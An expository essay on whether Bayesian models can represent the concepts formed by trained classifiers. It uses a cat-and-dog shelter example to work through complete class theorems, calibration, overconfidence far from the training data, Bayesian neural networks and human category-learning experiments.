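# Whether Bayesian models can represent the concepts that learned systems form

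## What the question asks and what would answer it

To build an image classifier that labels photographs as cats or dogs, engineers show a neural network thousands of photographs that people have labelled, and adjust its weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) until its outputs agree with the labels. Nobody writes down what makes an animal a cat. The trained network can still sort photographs it was not trained on, so it has acquired a concept in the modest sense of a way of grouping things that a system uses to predict, decide or generalise.

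A Bayesian model describes uncertainty with probabilities and revises them as data come in. Statisticians use such models to analyse data, and cognitive scientists use them to describe how people see, reason and learn words. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, name three tenets that these models share. A number measures each degree of belief, the numbers obey the axioms of probability, and a set rule updates them when new information arrives. The rule is usually conditionalisation, which replaces each old probability with the probability given what one has observed. Whether a Bayesian model can represent the concepts that a trained system forms depends on the kind of concept and on how strictly one defines "represent".

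### Four senses of "concept"

In the most literal sense, the classifier's concept is its decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible photographs that separates those it labels cats from those it labels dogs. People supplied the two labels, and the network learned where to put the boundary. A model of the boundary needs little more than the probability of each label given the photograph.

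A system trained on the same photographs without labels may still group them, even though nobody has told it how many groups there are or what should distinguish them. It might separate cats from dogs, long hair from short hair, or indoor pictures from outdoor ones.

A concept can also be a new feature. Suppose a quantity inside the network comes to track whether an animal's ears stand up. With this feature, "animals with upright ears are mostly cats" is a short hypothesis. With only pixel values, the same hypothesis is too long and complicated for any learner to try. Such a concept adds to the vocabulary in which hypotheses are written. This is awkward for Bayesian models because each one assigns probability over a hypothesis space, the full set of possibilities the model allows, and somebody has to specify that set.

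People also use the word "concept" for a line between good and bad outcomes. A shelter might use the classifier to send animals to a cat room or a dog run, and putting a terrier in with the cats is worse than putting a cat alone in a run. A system that has learned which results are acceptable has also learned a grouping, but where the line should fall depends on what somebody wants or what some norm requires, which can't be learned from photographs alone, however many there are.

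### Probability and information in one small case

Suppose that a shelter takes in equal numbers of cats and dogs, and that 90 per cent of the cats and 30 per cent of the dogs have upright ears. The classifier detects only whether the ears in each photograph are upright. The kind of animal is a latent variable, a quantity in the model that the classifier never observes directly and so has to infer.

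The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data, here 0.5 for "cat". The likelihood is the probability of the data given the hypothesis, here 0.9 for upright ears given a cat and 0.3 given a dog. Bayes's theorem combines them into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data:

P(cat | upright ears) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The posterior predictive is the probability of the next observation, averaged over the hypotheses with each weighted by its posterior probability. If 80 per cent of cat photographs and no dog photographs show slit pupils, and ears and pupils are independent given the kind of animal, then the probability that the next picture of this animal shows slit pupils is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6, up from 0.4 before anyone saw the ears.

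The prior's influence is easy to underrate. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, give the example of a blood test that detects 99.5 per cent of lung cancers and wrongly flags one per cent of healthy people. For a 30-year-old man whose prior probability of cancer is 0.005, a positive result raises the probability to only 0.33. For a 90-year-old lifelong smoker with a prior of one in three, the same result raises it to 0.98.

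Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution. For a variable C, it is H(C) = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), measured in bits. It is one bit when two answers are equally likely and zero when the answer is certain. An observation x reduces uncertainty by H(C) − H(C|x). In the shelter, upright ears reduce the entropy of the animal's label by 0.19 bits, from 1 to 0.81. Floppy ears reduce it by 0.46 bits, to 0.54, because they lower the probability of "cat" to 0.125. Averaged over both kinds of ear, a photograph reduces the entropy by about 0.30 bits.

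The average can never be negative, but a single observation can leave a learner less certain than before. If three quarters of the animals were dogs, seeing upright ears would raise the probability of "cat" from 0.25 to 0.5, and the entropy would rise from 0.81 bits to 1 bit.

A claim that some concept "reduces uncertainty" is therefore incomplete unless C is specified. In the calculation above, C was the label of this animal. The category scheme itself, the division into cats and dogs, had probability 1 throughout, so its entropy was zero before and after the photograph, and the model could learn nothing about it. To learn a scheme, a model must assign some probability to each of several schemes, such as a two-way division into cats and dogs and a three-way division into cats, small dogs and large dogs. Uncertainty about the scheme can fall while uncertainty about the label rises. For example,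 a learner that becomes sure there are three kinds of animal may become less sure which kind is in front of it.

The meaning of a word is yet another variable. Someone who hears a Spanish speaker call an obvious cat "gato" has no doubt about the animal's label, but may wonder whether the word means "cat" or "pet". If the two meanings start out equally likely, half the animals in a shelter are cats, and the speaker picks at random from those the word applies to, one example moves the odds to two to one in favour of "cat". That reduces uncertainty about the meaning by only 0.08 bits.

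### Why "it can be described as Bayesian" is a weak claim

The weakest claim one could make about a classifier is that some Bayesian model gives the same outputs. A theorem in statistics shows that this claim rules out little. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) considered the class of procedures that are best on average under some prior. He proved that, "under some weak conditions", for any procedure outside this class, some procedure inside it does at least as well in every possible state of the world. Statisticians call results of this type complete class theorems.

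The theorem's terms need careful definition because people who cite it often leave them out. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2021) defines a decision problem as a set of possible states θ, a set of actions, a loss for each action in each state, and a probability distribution over observations for each state. A decision procedure δ maps observations to actions, using a random draw if needed. Its risk r(θ, δ) is its expected loss when θ is the true state. One procedure dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it. A procedure is Bayes if, for some prior over the states, no other procedure has a lower average risk under that prior.

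When the set of states is finite, every admissible procedure is Bayes for some prior, and every procedure that is Bayes for a prior that gives every state positive probability is admissible. In the shelter example, the two states are cat and dog, and there are four simple rules for guessing which one an animal is from its ears. If all mistakes are equally bad, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Cats labelled "dog" | Dogs labelled "cat" | Prior probability of "cat" for which the rule is best |
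|---|---|---|---|
| Upright ears "cat", floppy ears "dog" | 10% | 30% | 0.25 to 0.875 |
| Always "cat" | 0% | 100% | 0.875 or more |
| Always "dog" | 100% | 0% | 0.25 or less |
| Upright ears "dog", floppy ears "cat" | 90% | 70% | none |

One can see why by plotting each rule as a point, with its error rate on cats on one axis and on dogs on the other. Choosing between two rules by tossing a coin, which may be biased, gives the points on the line between them, so the achievable rules fill a convex region. The admissible ones lie along its lower-left edge. One can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that the whole region lies on one side, and the line's slope gives the prior.

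The only rules that fail the test are the backwards rule and random mixtures such as tossing a fair coin to choose between the two "always" rules, which the first rule beats on both counts. A classifier that outputs "dog" without looking at the photograph passes, because its choice is optimal for a reasoner who expects few cats. It is hard to see what we learn about such a classifier by calling it Bayesian.

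With infinitely many states, the theorem needs more conditions and its conclusion is weaker. A typical version, as Duanmu and Roy describe it, requires the set of parameters to be closed and bounded and the loss to vary continuously with them. When the parameters range over all the real numbers, admissible procedures are in general not Bayes. Under further conditions they are limits of Bayes procedures, but such limits may be neither Bayes nor admissible. The standard example is the sample mean as an estimate of the centre of a bell curve under squared error. It is not Bayes for any proper prior, but it is the limit of Bayes estimates as the prior becomes ever flatter. Duanmu and Roy recover an equivalence for arbitrary problems by slightly weakening the notion of admissibility and allowing priors to take infinitesimal values. They note that without such changes the technical conditions regularly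 exclude nonparametric problems, in which no finite list of numbers describes the unknown. Learning to classify photographs from scratch is naturally a nonparametric problem.

If we treat the distributions of cat pictures and dog pictures as given, there are two states and the exact result applies. Any classifier that no other matches or beats on both error rates is then a Bayes classifier for some share of cats. The result probably doesn't cover a real network, because a better network would make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

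*Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau and colleagues, 2010) says that there is always a prior and a loss function under which observed decisions are optimal, but does not state at that point that the decisions must be admissible. Without that condition, the claim is trivially true if the modeller may choose the losses as well as the prior. The backwards rule is optimal if wrong answers carry less loss than right ones, and any behaviour is optimal if every outcome carries the same loss. *What is value* (Friston and colleagues, 2012) does state the condition, and adds that the prior and loss function need not be unique. In the shelter example, doubling the loss for mistaking a cat for a dog changes the best rule exactly as doubling the odds of a cat would, so outputs alone cannot show which of the two has changed.

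In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022), Isomura and colleagues apply the theorem directly to networks. They argue that a network that minimises a cost function performs Bayesian inference under some prior beliefs and some generative model, meaning a model of how hidden causes produce the data. The theorem establishes only that such a model exists. Further work is needed to identify the model and to determine whether the network will continue to behave as the model predicts.

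### The charge that Bayesian models fit anything

Cognitive psychologists have debated a practical version of this worry. Bowers and Davis argue that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods and utility functions (which score how good each outcome is) after seeing the data, until almost any behaviour appears near-optimal.

Some Bayesian models can be made to fit further findings by changing the prior. In 2002, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained why objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast. Low contrast makes the sensory evidence vaguer, so a prior that favours slow motion pulls the estimate down. They admitted that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Later experiments found that the effect can reverse at higher speeds, and Stocker and Simoncelli replied that the model could fit this too if the prior rose again at high speeds. Dennis Norris's Bayesian model of reading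 based a word's prior probability on its frequency in the language. Earlier experiments had shown that the age at which people learn a word also affects how fast they recognise it, and Norris argued that such factors could also go into the prior.

Goalkeepers save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, but nearly all of them jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie explained jumping early as optimal by supposing that keepers also want to avoid the distress of conceding a goal while standing still. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable, but point out that if keepers had waited, that would have counted as optimal too, simply because keepers want to stop goals.

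In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, Jones and Love (2011) ask researchers to separate progress in the mathematics of inference from progress in explaining minds. They call work that neglects psychological mechanism "Bayesian Fundamentalism" and prefer an "Enlightenment" that combines the study of mechanism with the analysis of what would be rational. In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) use case studies to argue that the choice of tasks is as much of a problem as the choice of models.

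Several of the modellers under attack replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2012). They distinguish a model, which makes specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon, from a framework, which is a set of tools for making models. Experiments can refute a model but not a framework, such as Bayesian inference or the germ theory of disease. Scientists keep or drop a framework depending on whether it keeps producing good models. Griffiths and colleagues also argue that Bayesian models have no more freedom than others. Someone who builds a neural network model of reading chooses an architecture, a learning algorithm, a starting point and a training set, and these choices act like a prior that no one has to state. Network models commonly make word recognition depend on the logarithm of frequency because that fits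 the data, whereas Norris's model explains why frequency matters at all.

Griffiths and colleagues also defend Bayesian models with a distinction due to the vision scientist David Marr. A computational-level account describes what problem a system solves and what would count as solving it. An algorithmic-level account describes the representations and steps the system uses, and an implementational-level account describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, the laws of aerodynamics explain much about how birds fly but leave open the arrangement of muscle and bone. Griffiths and colleagues place most Bayesian models of cognition at the computational level, and doubt that anyone holds the stronger view that people literally multiply priors by likelihoods. Chater, Oaksford, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011) similarly replied to Jones and Love that Bayesian Fundamentalism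 does not exist, and that the field does compare rival models and care about mechanism. Bowers and Davis (2012) were unpersuaded, and wrote in their rejoinder that it is not always clear that the explanation offered amounts to more than the claim that people perform near the optimum.

The defence of the framework seems right, and nobody should expect an experiment to refute Bayes's theorem, but the defence gives less support to the slow-motion prior or the goalkeeper example. Any scientific hypothesis can survive by adjustment, but that does not justify these particular adjustments. Griffiths and colleagues grant that an argument for optimality needs strong constraints on its assumptions, and they cite an example that has them. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested how well people predict everyday quantities. They first collected data on how those quantities are distributed in the world,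 then derived the model's predictions from those data.

### Three stricter standards

That example suggests that the minimum standard should be predicting behaviour on new data with the model's prior fixed in advance. A modeller who sees a classifier follow the ears can only conclude that its prior for "cat" lies between 0.25 and 0.875. Another modeller might first look up the shelter's intake records, find that a fifth of the animals are cats and set the prior at 0.2. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule under that prior is to output "dog" every time, so a single "cat" would refute the model.

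A Bayesian model that matches a learned system's outputs succeeds at the computational level. This makes it an as-if description, which implies nothing about how the system produces those outputs. That is enough for many purposes, such as predicting where a classifier will fail.

A different standard requires that the model's quantities can be found inside the system. This standard belongs to the algorithmic and implementational levels. According to Bowers and Davis, the system must store priors as probability distributions, compute likelihoods from incoming data, and multiply the two, for the favoured hypothesis and at least some of the alternatives. A system can meet the first standard and fail this one. Griffiths and colleagues cite work by Shi and others on a model that only stores past examples and weights them by their similarity to the present case. It approximates Bayesian inference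 because the stored examples serve as the prior and similarity serves as the likelihood, but it represents neither quantity explicitly. For this reason, Colombo and colleagues hold that a Bayesian model's accurate predictions do not by themselves justify believing that its parts exist in the brain, particularly when other formal theories of uncertainty are available and seldom tried.

Showing that a system represents a quantity is also difficult. Neuroscientists often train a decoder, a program that uses patterns of brain activity to recover what a person was looking at. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, caution that a successful decoder shows only that the information is present in a region. Claiming that the region represents the information implies that the information serves to inform other regions, which requires evidence about its effects on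 those regions and on behaviour. The same caution applies to trained networks, but the evidence is much easier to get because an experimenter can read and alter every internal value.

The most demanding standard is that *the model explains how the concept arose*. Marr's levels have no separate place for this, since they describe a system that already works, but one can ask about origins at each level. At the computational level, the answer explains why the grouping is useful. Griffiths and colleagues describe their explanations this way, suggesting that people may do what they do because it fits the optimal solution, much as natural selection might favour one mechanism over another. Bowers and Davis object that many features of a mind come from its biology, its evolutionary history and the limits of its machinery, and have no bearing on what would be optimal for the task.

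An account that shows only that separating cats from dogs was useful leaves out the trained network's history, which includes its architecture, its data and the order of its weight updates. Bayesian accounts also have a difficulty of their own. If "cat" was in the hypothesis space from the beginning, the model can explain how a learner came to favour it over the alternatives, but not where the hypothesis came from.

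## Describing a boundary between categories that were given

A concept is easiest to put into a Bayesian model when people have already supplied the categories as labels. If the labels for a set of photographs are "cat" and "dog", for example, the hypothesis space for each photograph contains only those two possibilities.

### What log loss rewards

Suppose that each photograph yields a single number x, such as a score for the length of the snout. Among cats, x follows a bell curve centred at 0. Among dogs it follows a bell curve centred at 2. Both curves have variance 1, and the shelter takes in equal numbers of cats and dogs. By Bayes's theorem, the odds of "dog" are the ratio of the heights of the two curves at x, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is a straight line:

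log [P(dog | x) / P(cat | x)] = x²/2 − (x − 2)²/2 = 2x − 2

These log-odds are zero at x = 1, so the two labels are equally probable there. At x = 1.5 the log-odds are 1, and the probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73.

An engineer who doesn't know the curves can still train a network to output these probabilities. Most classifiers learn by minimising log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. Let q be the true share of dogs among animals with a given x, and p the network's output for "dog". The average loss at that x is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. At x = 1.5, the average loss is 0.84 bits for an output of 0.73 and 1 bit for an output of 0.5. It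 rises to 1.80 bits for an output of 0.99, because 27 per cent of these animals are cats.

Richard and Lippmann proved this result for log loss and squared error in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (1991), and credited Duda and Hart (1973) with the two-class case for squared error. They complained that researchers often treated network outputs as likelihoods, or as yes-or-no values that should be near zero or one. But an output of 0.73 may only mean that the categories overlap.

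The proofs assume unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit the posterior. To test how much these assumptions matter, Richard and Lippmann trained small networks on artificial problems with known posteriors, one of which had three bell curves of variance 1. With 4,000 examples per class and 24 hidden units, the outputs matched the true posteriors closely. The match got worse with fewer examples or fewer units. It was also poor at values of x that were rare in every class, since errors there hardly affect the average loss.

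The boundary can consist of more than one point. If the dogs' curve had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the log-odds would be quadratic in x and the more probable category would change at two points, −2.57 and 1.24. An animal at −3 would then more probably be a dog, because dogs vary more. Ito and Srinivasan (2001), in *Bayesian decision theory on three layered neural networks*, observe that the log-odds are a low-degree polynomial for most familiar distributions. In such cases, a network with a few hidden units can approximate the posterior even if the distribution isn't specified in advance.

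A conventional Bayesian classifier estimates the prior and the likelihoods separately and multiplies them. A network trained on log loss estimates the posterior directly, so even if its outputs closely match a Bayesian model's, we have no reason to expect that it stores a prior. The match only lets us describe the network as if it applied Bayes' rule.

### How costs move the boundary

So far the best label has been the more probable one, which is right only if both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose that calling a dog "cat" is nine times as bad as calling a cat "dog". The better label on average is then "dog" whenever its probability exceeds 0.1, or equivalently when the log-odds exceed −2.20. This moves the boundary from 1 to about −0.10 without changing the probabilities that the model assigns to the categories. The share of dogs that the classifier misses falls from 16 to 2 per cent, while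 the share of cats that it labels "dog" rises from 16 to 54 per cent.

As with the ears, a change in the prior can affect the labels exactly as a change in costs does, but the probabilities show which of the two has changed:

| Situation | Boundary | P(dog) at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, equal costs | 1 | 0.73 |
| Equal numbers, missing a dog costs nine times as much | −0.10 | 0.73 |
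| Nine dogs for every cat, equal costs | −0.10 | 0.96 |

Richard and Lippmann point out that a trained network is easy to adapt to a new prior, because the prior enters the posterior only as a multiplier. To use the network at a shelter with a different mix of animals, one divides each output by that class's share of the training data, multiplies by its share at the new shelter, and rescales the results to sum to one. This changes the 0.73 in the first row to the 0.96 in the third without retraining.

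A decision boundary therefore depends on both a posterior and the losses assigned to errors. Those losses depend on what somebody wants, as when the categories are acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. A Bayesian model of a given category should represent the posterior and the losses separately.

### Calibration

Real networks' outputs often differ from the posterior even on familiar kinds of input. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, when it gives "dog" a probability of 0.73, the animal is a dog 73 per cent of the time. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues which found that modern networks are accurate but typically overconfident. The size of the error depends on the architecture, the training procedure and the data set, according to earlier work summarised in *Complex-Valued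 Unitary Representations as Classification Heads for Improved Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

Overconfidence can do harm without changing which label is more probable. A network whose log-odds are twice what they should be, 4x − 4 instead of 2x − 2, still switches labels at x = 1, so it makes the same decisions as the correct model when both kinds of error are equally bad. But at x = 1.5 it gives "dog" a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.73. If missing a dog is nine times as bad as a false alarm, an engineer who trusts these probabilities will put the boundary at 0.45 instead of −0.10, and the classifier will miss 6 per cent of dogs instead of 2.

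The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the log-odds by one constant chosen on held-out data. Here the constant is 2, and dividing by it corrects the log-odds exactly. But a single constant can't correct a network that is overconfident about some animals and underconfident about others.

Calibration is also a weak requirement, because a classifier can meet it without any concept of a dog. Half the animals in the shelter are dogs, so a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every animal is perfectly calibrated.

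### Confidence far from the data

At x = 10 the log-odds are 18, and the model gives "cat" a probability of about 1.5 in a hundred million. Yet fewer than one dog in a quadrillion would score as high as 10. Both categories explain the observation very poorly, and "dog" gets nearly all the probability because it explains it slightly less poorly. This result is correct if the animal must be a cat or a dog. But the output doesn't show that the animal is probably neither, because a posterior over two labels depends only on how well each explains the observation relative to the other.

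A doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), illustrates this with a cat-and-dog network that has to return some value for a picture of a pizza. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare list "none of the above" as a limitation of this kind of classification. A modeller can add it as a third category. If one animal in a hundred is neither a cat nor a dog, and such animals have scores spread evenly between −50 and 50, then the probability of "neither" is above 0.9999 at x = 10 but only 0.0004 at x = 1.5. However, the modeller has to decide what the other animals look like without any examples, because the labelled photographs show only cats and dogs.

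Even with two categories, the answer at x = 10 depends on assumptions that can't be tested with ordinary data. Suppose that one measurement in a million is faulty and could fall anywhere between −50 and 50, whichever animal is in the picture. A few thousand photographs would almost certainly include no faulty measurements, and at x = 1.5 the probability of "dog" is still 0.73. At x = 10 it drops to 0.5, because nearly every measurement that far out is faulty and so carries no information about the animal.

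Many networks could not express that drop. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing. The paper proves that the confidence in one class therefore approaches 1 for almost every starting input, provided that no region gives two classes exactly the same slopes. A normally trained network almost certainly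 meets this condition.

The theorem assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, but pixel values have a maximum, so it doesn't apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. If an input gives no clue to its class, the network's confidence should be 10 per cent. Average confidence was 94.9 per cent on new photographs of the same kinds of object, 80.0 per cent on pictures of house numbers and 82.5 per cent on noise. When they also trained the network to give all ten classes equal probability on the most misleading noise they could find, confidence fell to 26.3 per cent on house numbers and 10.0 per cent on noise, with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training set, confidence was still 76.4 per cent. This fix seems to work mainly for inputs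 that are obviously unlike the training data.

A two-curve model of the network's own concept can match the network's outputs where photographs are common and be wrong elsewhere. Temperature scaling doesn't help, since a straight line divided by a constant still goes to infinity. Brittleness under changes in the data also remains a practical problem, and *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a significant barrier to deployment.

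### Adversarial examples

Someone can also make a classifier get an input wrong by altering the input so slightly that people see no difference. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

This is hard with one feature, since an animal at 1.5 has to move by 0.5 to cross the boundary, but tiny changes to many features add up. For example, a classifier's log-odds for "dog" might be a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with every weight equal to 0.02 or −0.02. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that favours "cat" lowers the log-odds by 2, which turns a probability of 0.73 for "dog" into 0.27. The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, does this to a real network by computing which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss.

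A person would still give the altered photograph the same label, so a model that describes the human category correctly will fail to predict the network's answer. One likely reason for the network's answer is that such photographs hardly ever occur in the training data, so the training loss does little to constrain the outputs for them. Richard and Lippmann found this weakness in their simulations. Hein and colleagues likewise expected adversarial examples to lie outside the region of natural images, but close to it. Training on noise reduced their network's confidence on such examples from 100 to 63 per cent, although the network had never trained on any.

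### What a Bayesian neural network adds

All the networks so far have had one fixed set of weights. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over possible weights, updates it on the training data D, and averages the predictions:

P(dog | x, D) = ∫ P(dog | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here θ is a complete set of weights. Whether ordinary training already amounts to drawing one θ from such a posterior is a separate question. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a term that measures how much the networks disagree. More data might reduce this disagreement, but it would not make the prediction at x = 1 more certain, because cats and dogs overlap there and every good network gives about 0.5.

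In the two-curve example, suppose the log-odds are w(x − 1) and the learner's posterior for the slope w is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Compared with fixing w at 2, averaging over this posterior leaves the boundary at x = 1 and barely changes the probability of "dog" at x = 1.5, from 0.73 to 0.72. At x = 10, it lowers the probability from near certainty to 0.975. The probability never exceeds 0.977, however large x becomes, because that is the probability that w is positive.

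Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a general version of this for two classes, using a standard approximation to the average. If the weights have a bell-curve distribution around their trained values, confidence far from the data stays below a limit that depends on the spread of the weights. This holds even if only the last layer's weights have such a distribution. The decision boundary does not move, so accuracy is unaffected. A wider prior lowers the limit but also makes the network less confident about ordinary photographs.

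A limit of 0.977 is still an odd output for x = 1,000,000. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) acknowledge that Bayesian ReLU networks can remain overconfident far from the training data, and they add infinitely many ReLU features so that uncertainty grows faster with distance. In the limit, the resulting model gives cat and dog equal probability. This is an improvement, but averaging over weights can't produce a third label.

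The main obstacle is computation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most trusted method for sampling from the posterior, is in practice limited to networks with a few hundred thousand weights, so larger networks need cruder approximations. The usual alternative is a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained independently from different starting points.

Recent comparisons mostly favour ensembles. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that they do better when the data change than Bayesian networks fitted by variational inference, which searches for the closest match within a simple family of distributions. It also concludes that calibration after training works well on familiar data and takes almost no extra computation. *JUCAL* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which ensembles matched or beat Bayesian networks on several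 measures, but adds that neither is reliably calibrated without further adjustment.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports a more direct test on networks that classify rows of a table. Ensembles beat their average member at every size tested. Sampling weights near one trained solution removed some of the avoidable error, but less than a plain ensemble did. According to the Danish thesis, Bayesian deep learning promises too much and generally lags behind standard methods. The thesis claims state-of-the-art calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs for its own technique, which varies the weights only in directions that leave the outputs on the training data unchanged.

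In these results, a careful account of uncertainty around a single solution does badly, but this doesn't count against Bayesian averaging as such. An ensemble is often read as a rough approximation to the integral in Bayesian averaging, one that samples a few very different solutions instead of many similar ones.

Adversarial examples are a clearer failure. Several papers, including a study by Smith and Gal on pictures of cats and dogs, had claimed that Bayesian neural networks are inherently robust to them. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found implementation errors in the earlier code and saw no sign of this robustness after correcting them. They then attacked their own Bayesian networks, including some fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Even fairly simple attacks changed the predicted labels and defeated attempts to detect the altered images by the networks' uncertainty.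 Other attacks made the networks reject ordinary images as unfamiliar. Since the failure also occurs with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most trusted sampling method, crude approximation can't be the whole explanation. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) instead trains Bayesian networks explicitly against attacks.

### When people see more examples of one category

The two-curve model also relies on an assumption about how the examples reached the learner. If a learner sees twelve cats and four dogs, cats may be three times as common, or the photographer may just have had more cat pictures. In the first case, the prior odds change and the boundary moves from 1 to 1.55, so the category "cat" gets wider. In the second, the boundary should stay at 1.

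Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, tested how people deal with this. The stimuli were rectangles containing a vertical line, which varied in either position or height. Everyone in the first experiment saw four examples of category B, with values between 73 and 87 per cent of the range. They also saw either four or twelve examples of category A, always spanning 21 to 43 per cent. The examples stayed on the screen while people judged new items, and the analysis focused on the gap between the categories.

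Among the 382 people analysed, those who chose between A and B picked A 7.4 percentage points more often after twelve examples (95 per cent interval 2.5 to 12.5). Among those who instead rated the probability of A, ratings rose by 2.0 points, which was not a reliable increase. A second experiment, with 300 people, left out category B and asked whether each new item belonged to A. There the extra examples reduced acceptance, by 13.3 points in yes-or-no answers and 12.4 points in probability ratings.

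A Bayesian model by Tenenbaum and Griffiths predicts the narrowing with one category. It assumes that examples are drawn at random from within the category, so a region half as wide makes each example it contains twice as probable. Four examples therefore raise the odds of the narrower region over the wider one by a factor of 16, and twelve raise them by a factor of 4,096. If no example has had a large value of A, it becomes improbable that the category includes such values. Extended in the obvious way to two categories, the model wrongly predicts narrowing there too. Nosofsky's generalized context model, which adds up an item's similarity to every stored example, correctly predicts the widening with two categories, but its basic form wrongly predicts widening with one category as well.

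Perhaps people assume a different sampling process when they see two categories. If the examples come from the whole population, the number from each category depends on how common that category is, not on its width. In a third experiment, with two categories and 298 people, Hendrickson and colleagues changed only the story about how the examples were chosen. People who heard that all sixteen objects had come at random from a catalogue treated category A as wider than did people who saw four examples of it. People who heard that a helpful teacher had picked eight extra examples of A answered much like those who saw four.

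Changing the story had the effect expected if people use the number of examples as evidence of how common a category is. It did not produce the narrowing that the original Bayesian model predicts when a teacher picks examples from within a category. Hendrickson and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian framework can accommodate all three experiments, but that it explains the widening only after the fact, since the model includes no reason why a second category should change what people assume about sampling. Bowers and Davis criticise Bayesian models for this kind of after-the-fact explanation. Here, though, the experimenters could manipulate the disputed assumption directly, and people's answers changed when they did.

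## Describing categories that a learner forms without labels

The volunteers who judged rectangles knew from the start whether there was one category or two. A system that receives photographs without labels has to infer how many groups there are and which photographs belong to each.

Statisticians usually approach this with a mixture model, which treats every animal as a draw from one of several components. Each component has a simple distribution of its own, such as a bell curve. With K components, the probability density of a measurement x is

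p(x) = π₁ f(x | θ₁) + π₂ f(x | θ₂) + … + π_K f(x | θ_K)

where π_k is the share of animals that come from component k, and θ_k holds its parameters, such as the centre of its curve. The two-curve model of snout lengths was a mixture with K = 2, and the labels revealed which component each animal came from. Without labels, the component is a latent variable. The animals that a model assigns to the same component form a cluster.

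*Rational approximations to rational models* (Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, 2010) describes two older psychological theories as the extremes of this approach. A prototype theory, in which people compare a new item with a typical member, gives each category one cluster. An exemplar theory, such as Nosofsky's generalized context model, gives each item its own cluster. A mixture model can use any number of clusters in between, but the number of possible groupings grows rapidly with the number of items. Three animals can be grouped in 5 ways and ten in 115,975.

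### When to open a new category

The psychologist John Anderson proposed a Bayesian solution in 1990 and 1991, the rational model of categorization. Animals arrive one at a time, and each either joins an existing cluster or starts a new one. After n animals, the prior probabilities for the next one are

P(joins a cluster with M members) = cM / ((1 − c) + cn)

P(starts a new cluster) = (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + cn)

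The coupling probability c is the prior probability that any two animals belong to the same cluster. Under this prior, a new animal is more likely to join a large cluster than a small one, and less likely to start its own cluster as n grows.

Suppose that c = 0.5 and the first four animals are all in one category. The fifth then has a prior probability of 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 of starting a new category. If its measurements have a likelihood of 0.01 under the old category and 0.1 under a new one, then

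P(new category | measurements) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.71

A new category has no members yet, so its likelihood of 0.1 is an average over all the centres and widths it might have. That average depends heavily on the modeller's prior. If the prior were spread over a much wider range of centres, the likelihood might be only 0.02, and the posterior probability of a new category would drop to 0.33.

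The model learns about the partition, which is the division of the animals into clusters. The partition's entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.86 bits because the fifth animal makes a previously unlikely grouping plausible. If that animal had fitted the old category ten times worse, the probability of a new category would have been 0.96 and the entropy would have fallen to 0.24 bits. The modeller fixed in advance the features and the family of shapes that a category may take, so the model has no uncertainty about either. The 0.71 is the probability that the animal belongs to a new category, not a degree of membership. This distinction matters when categories are vague.

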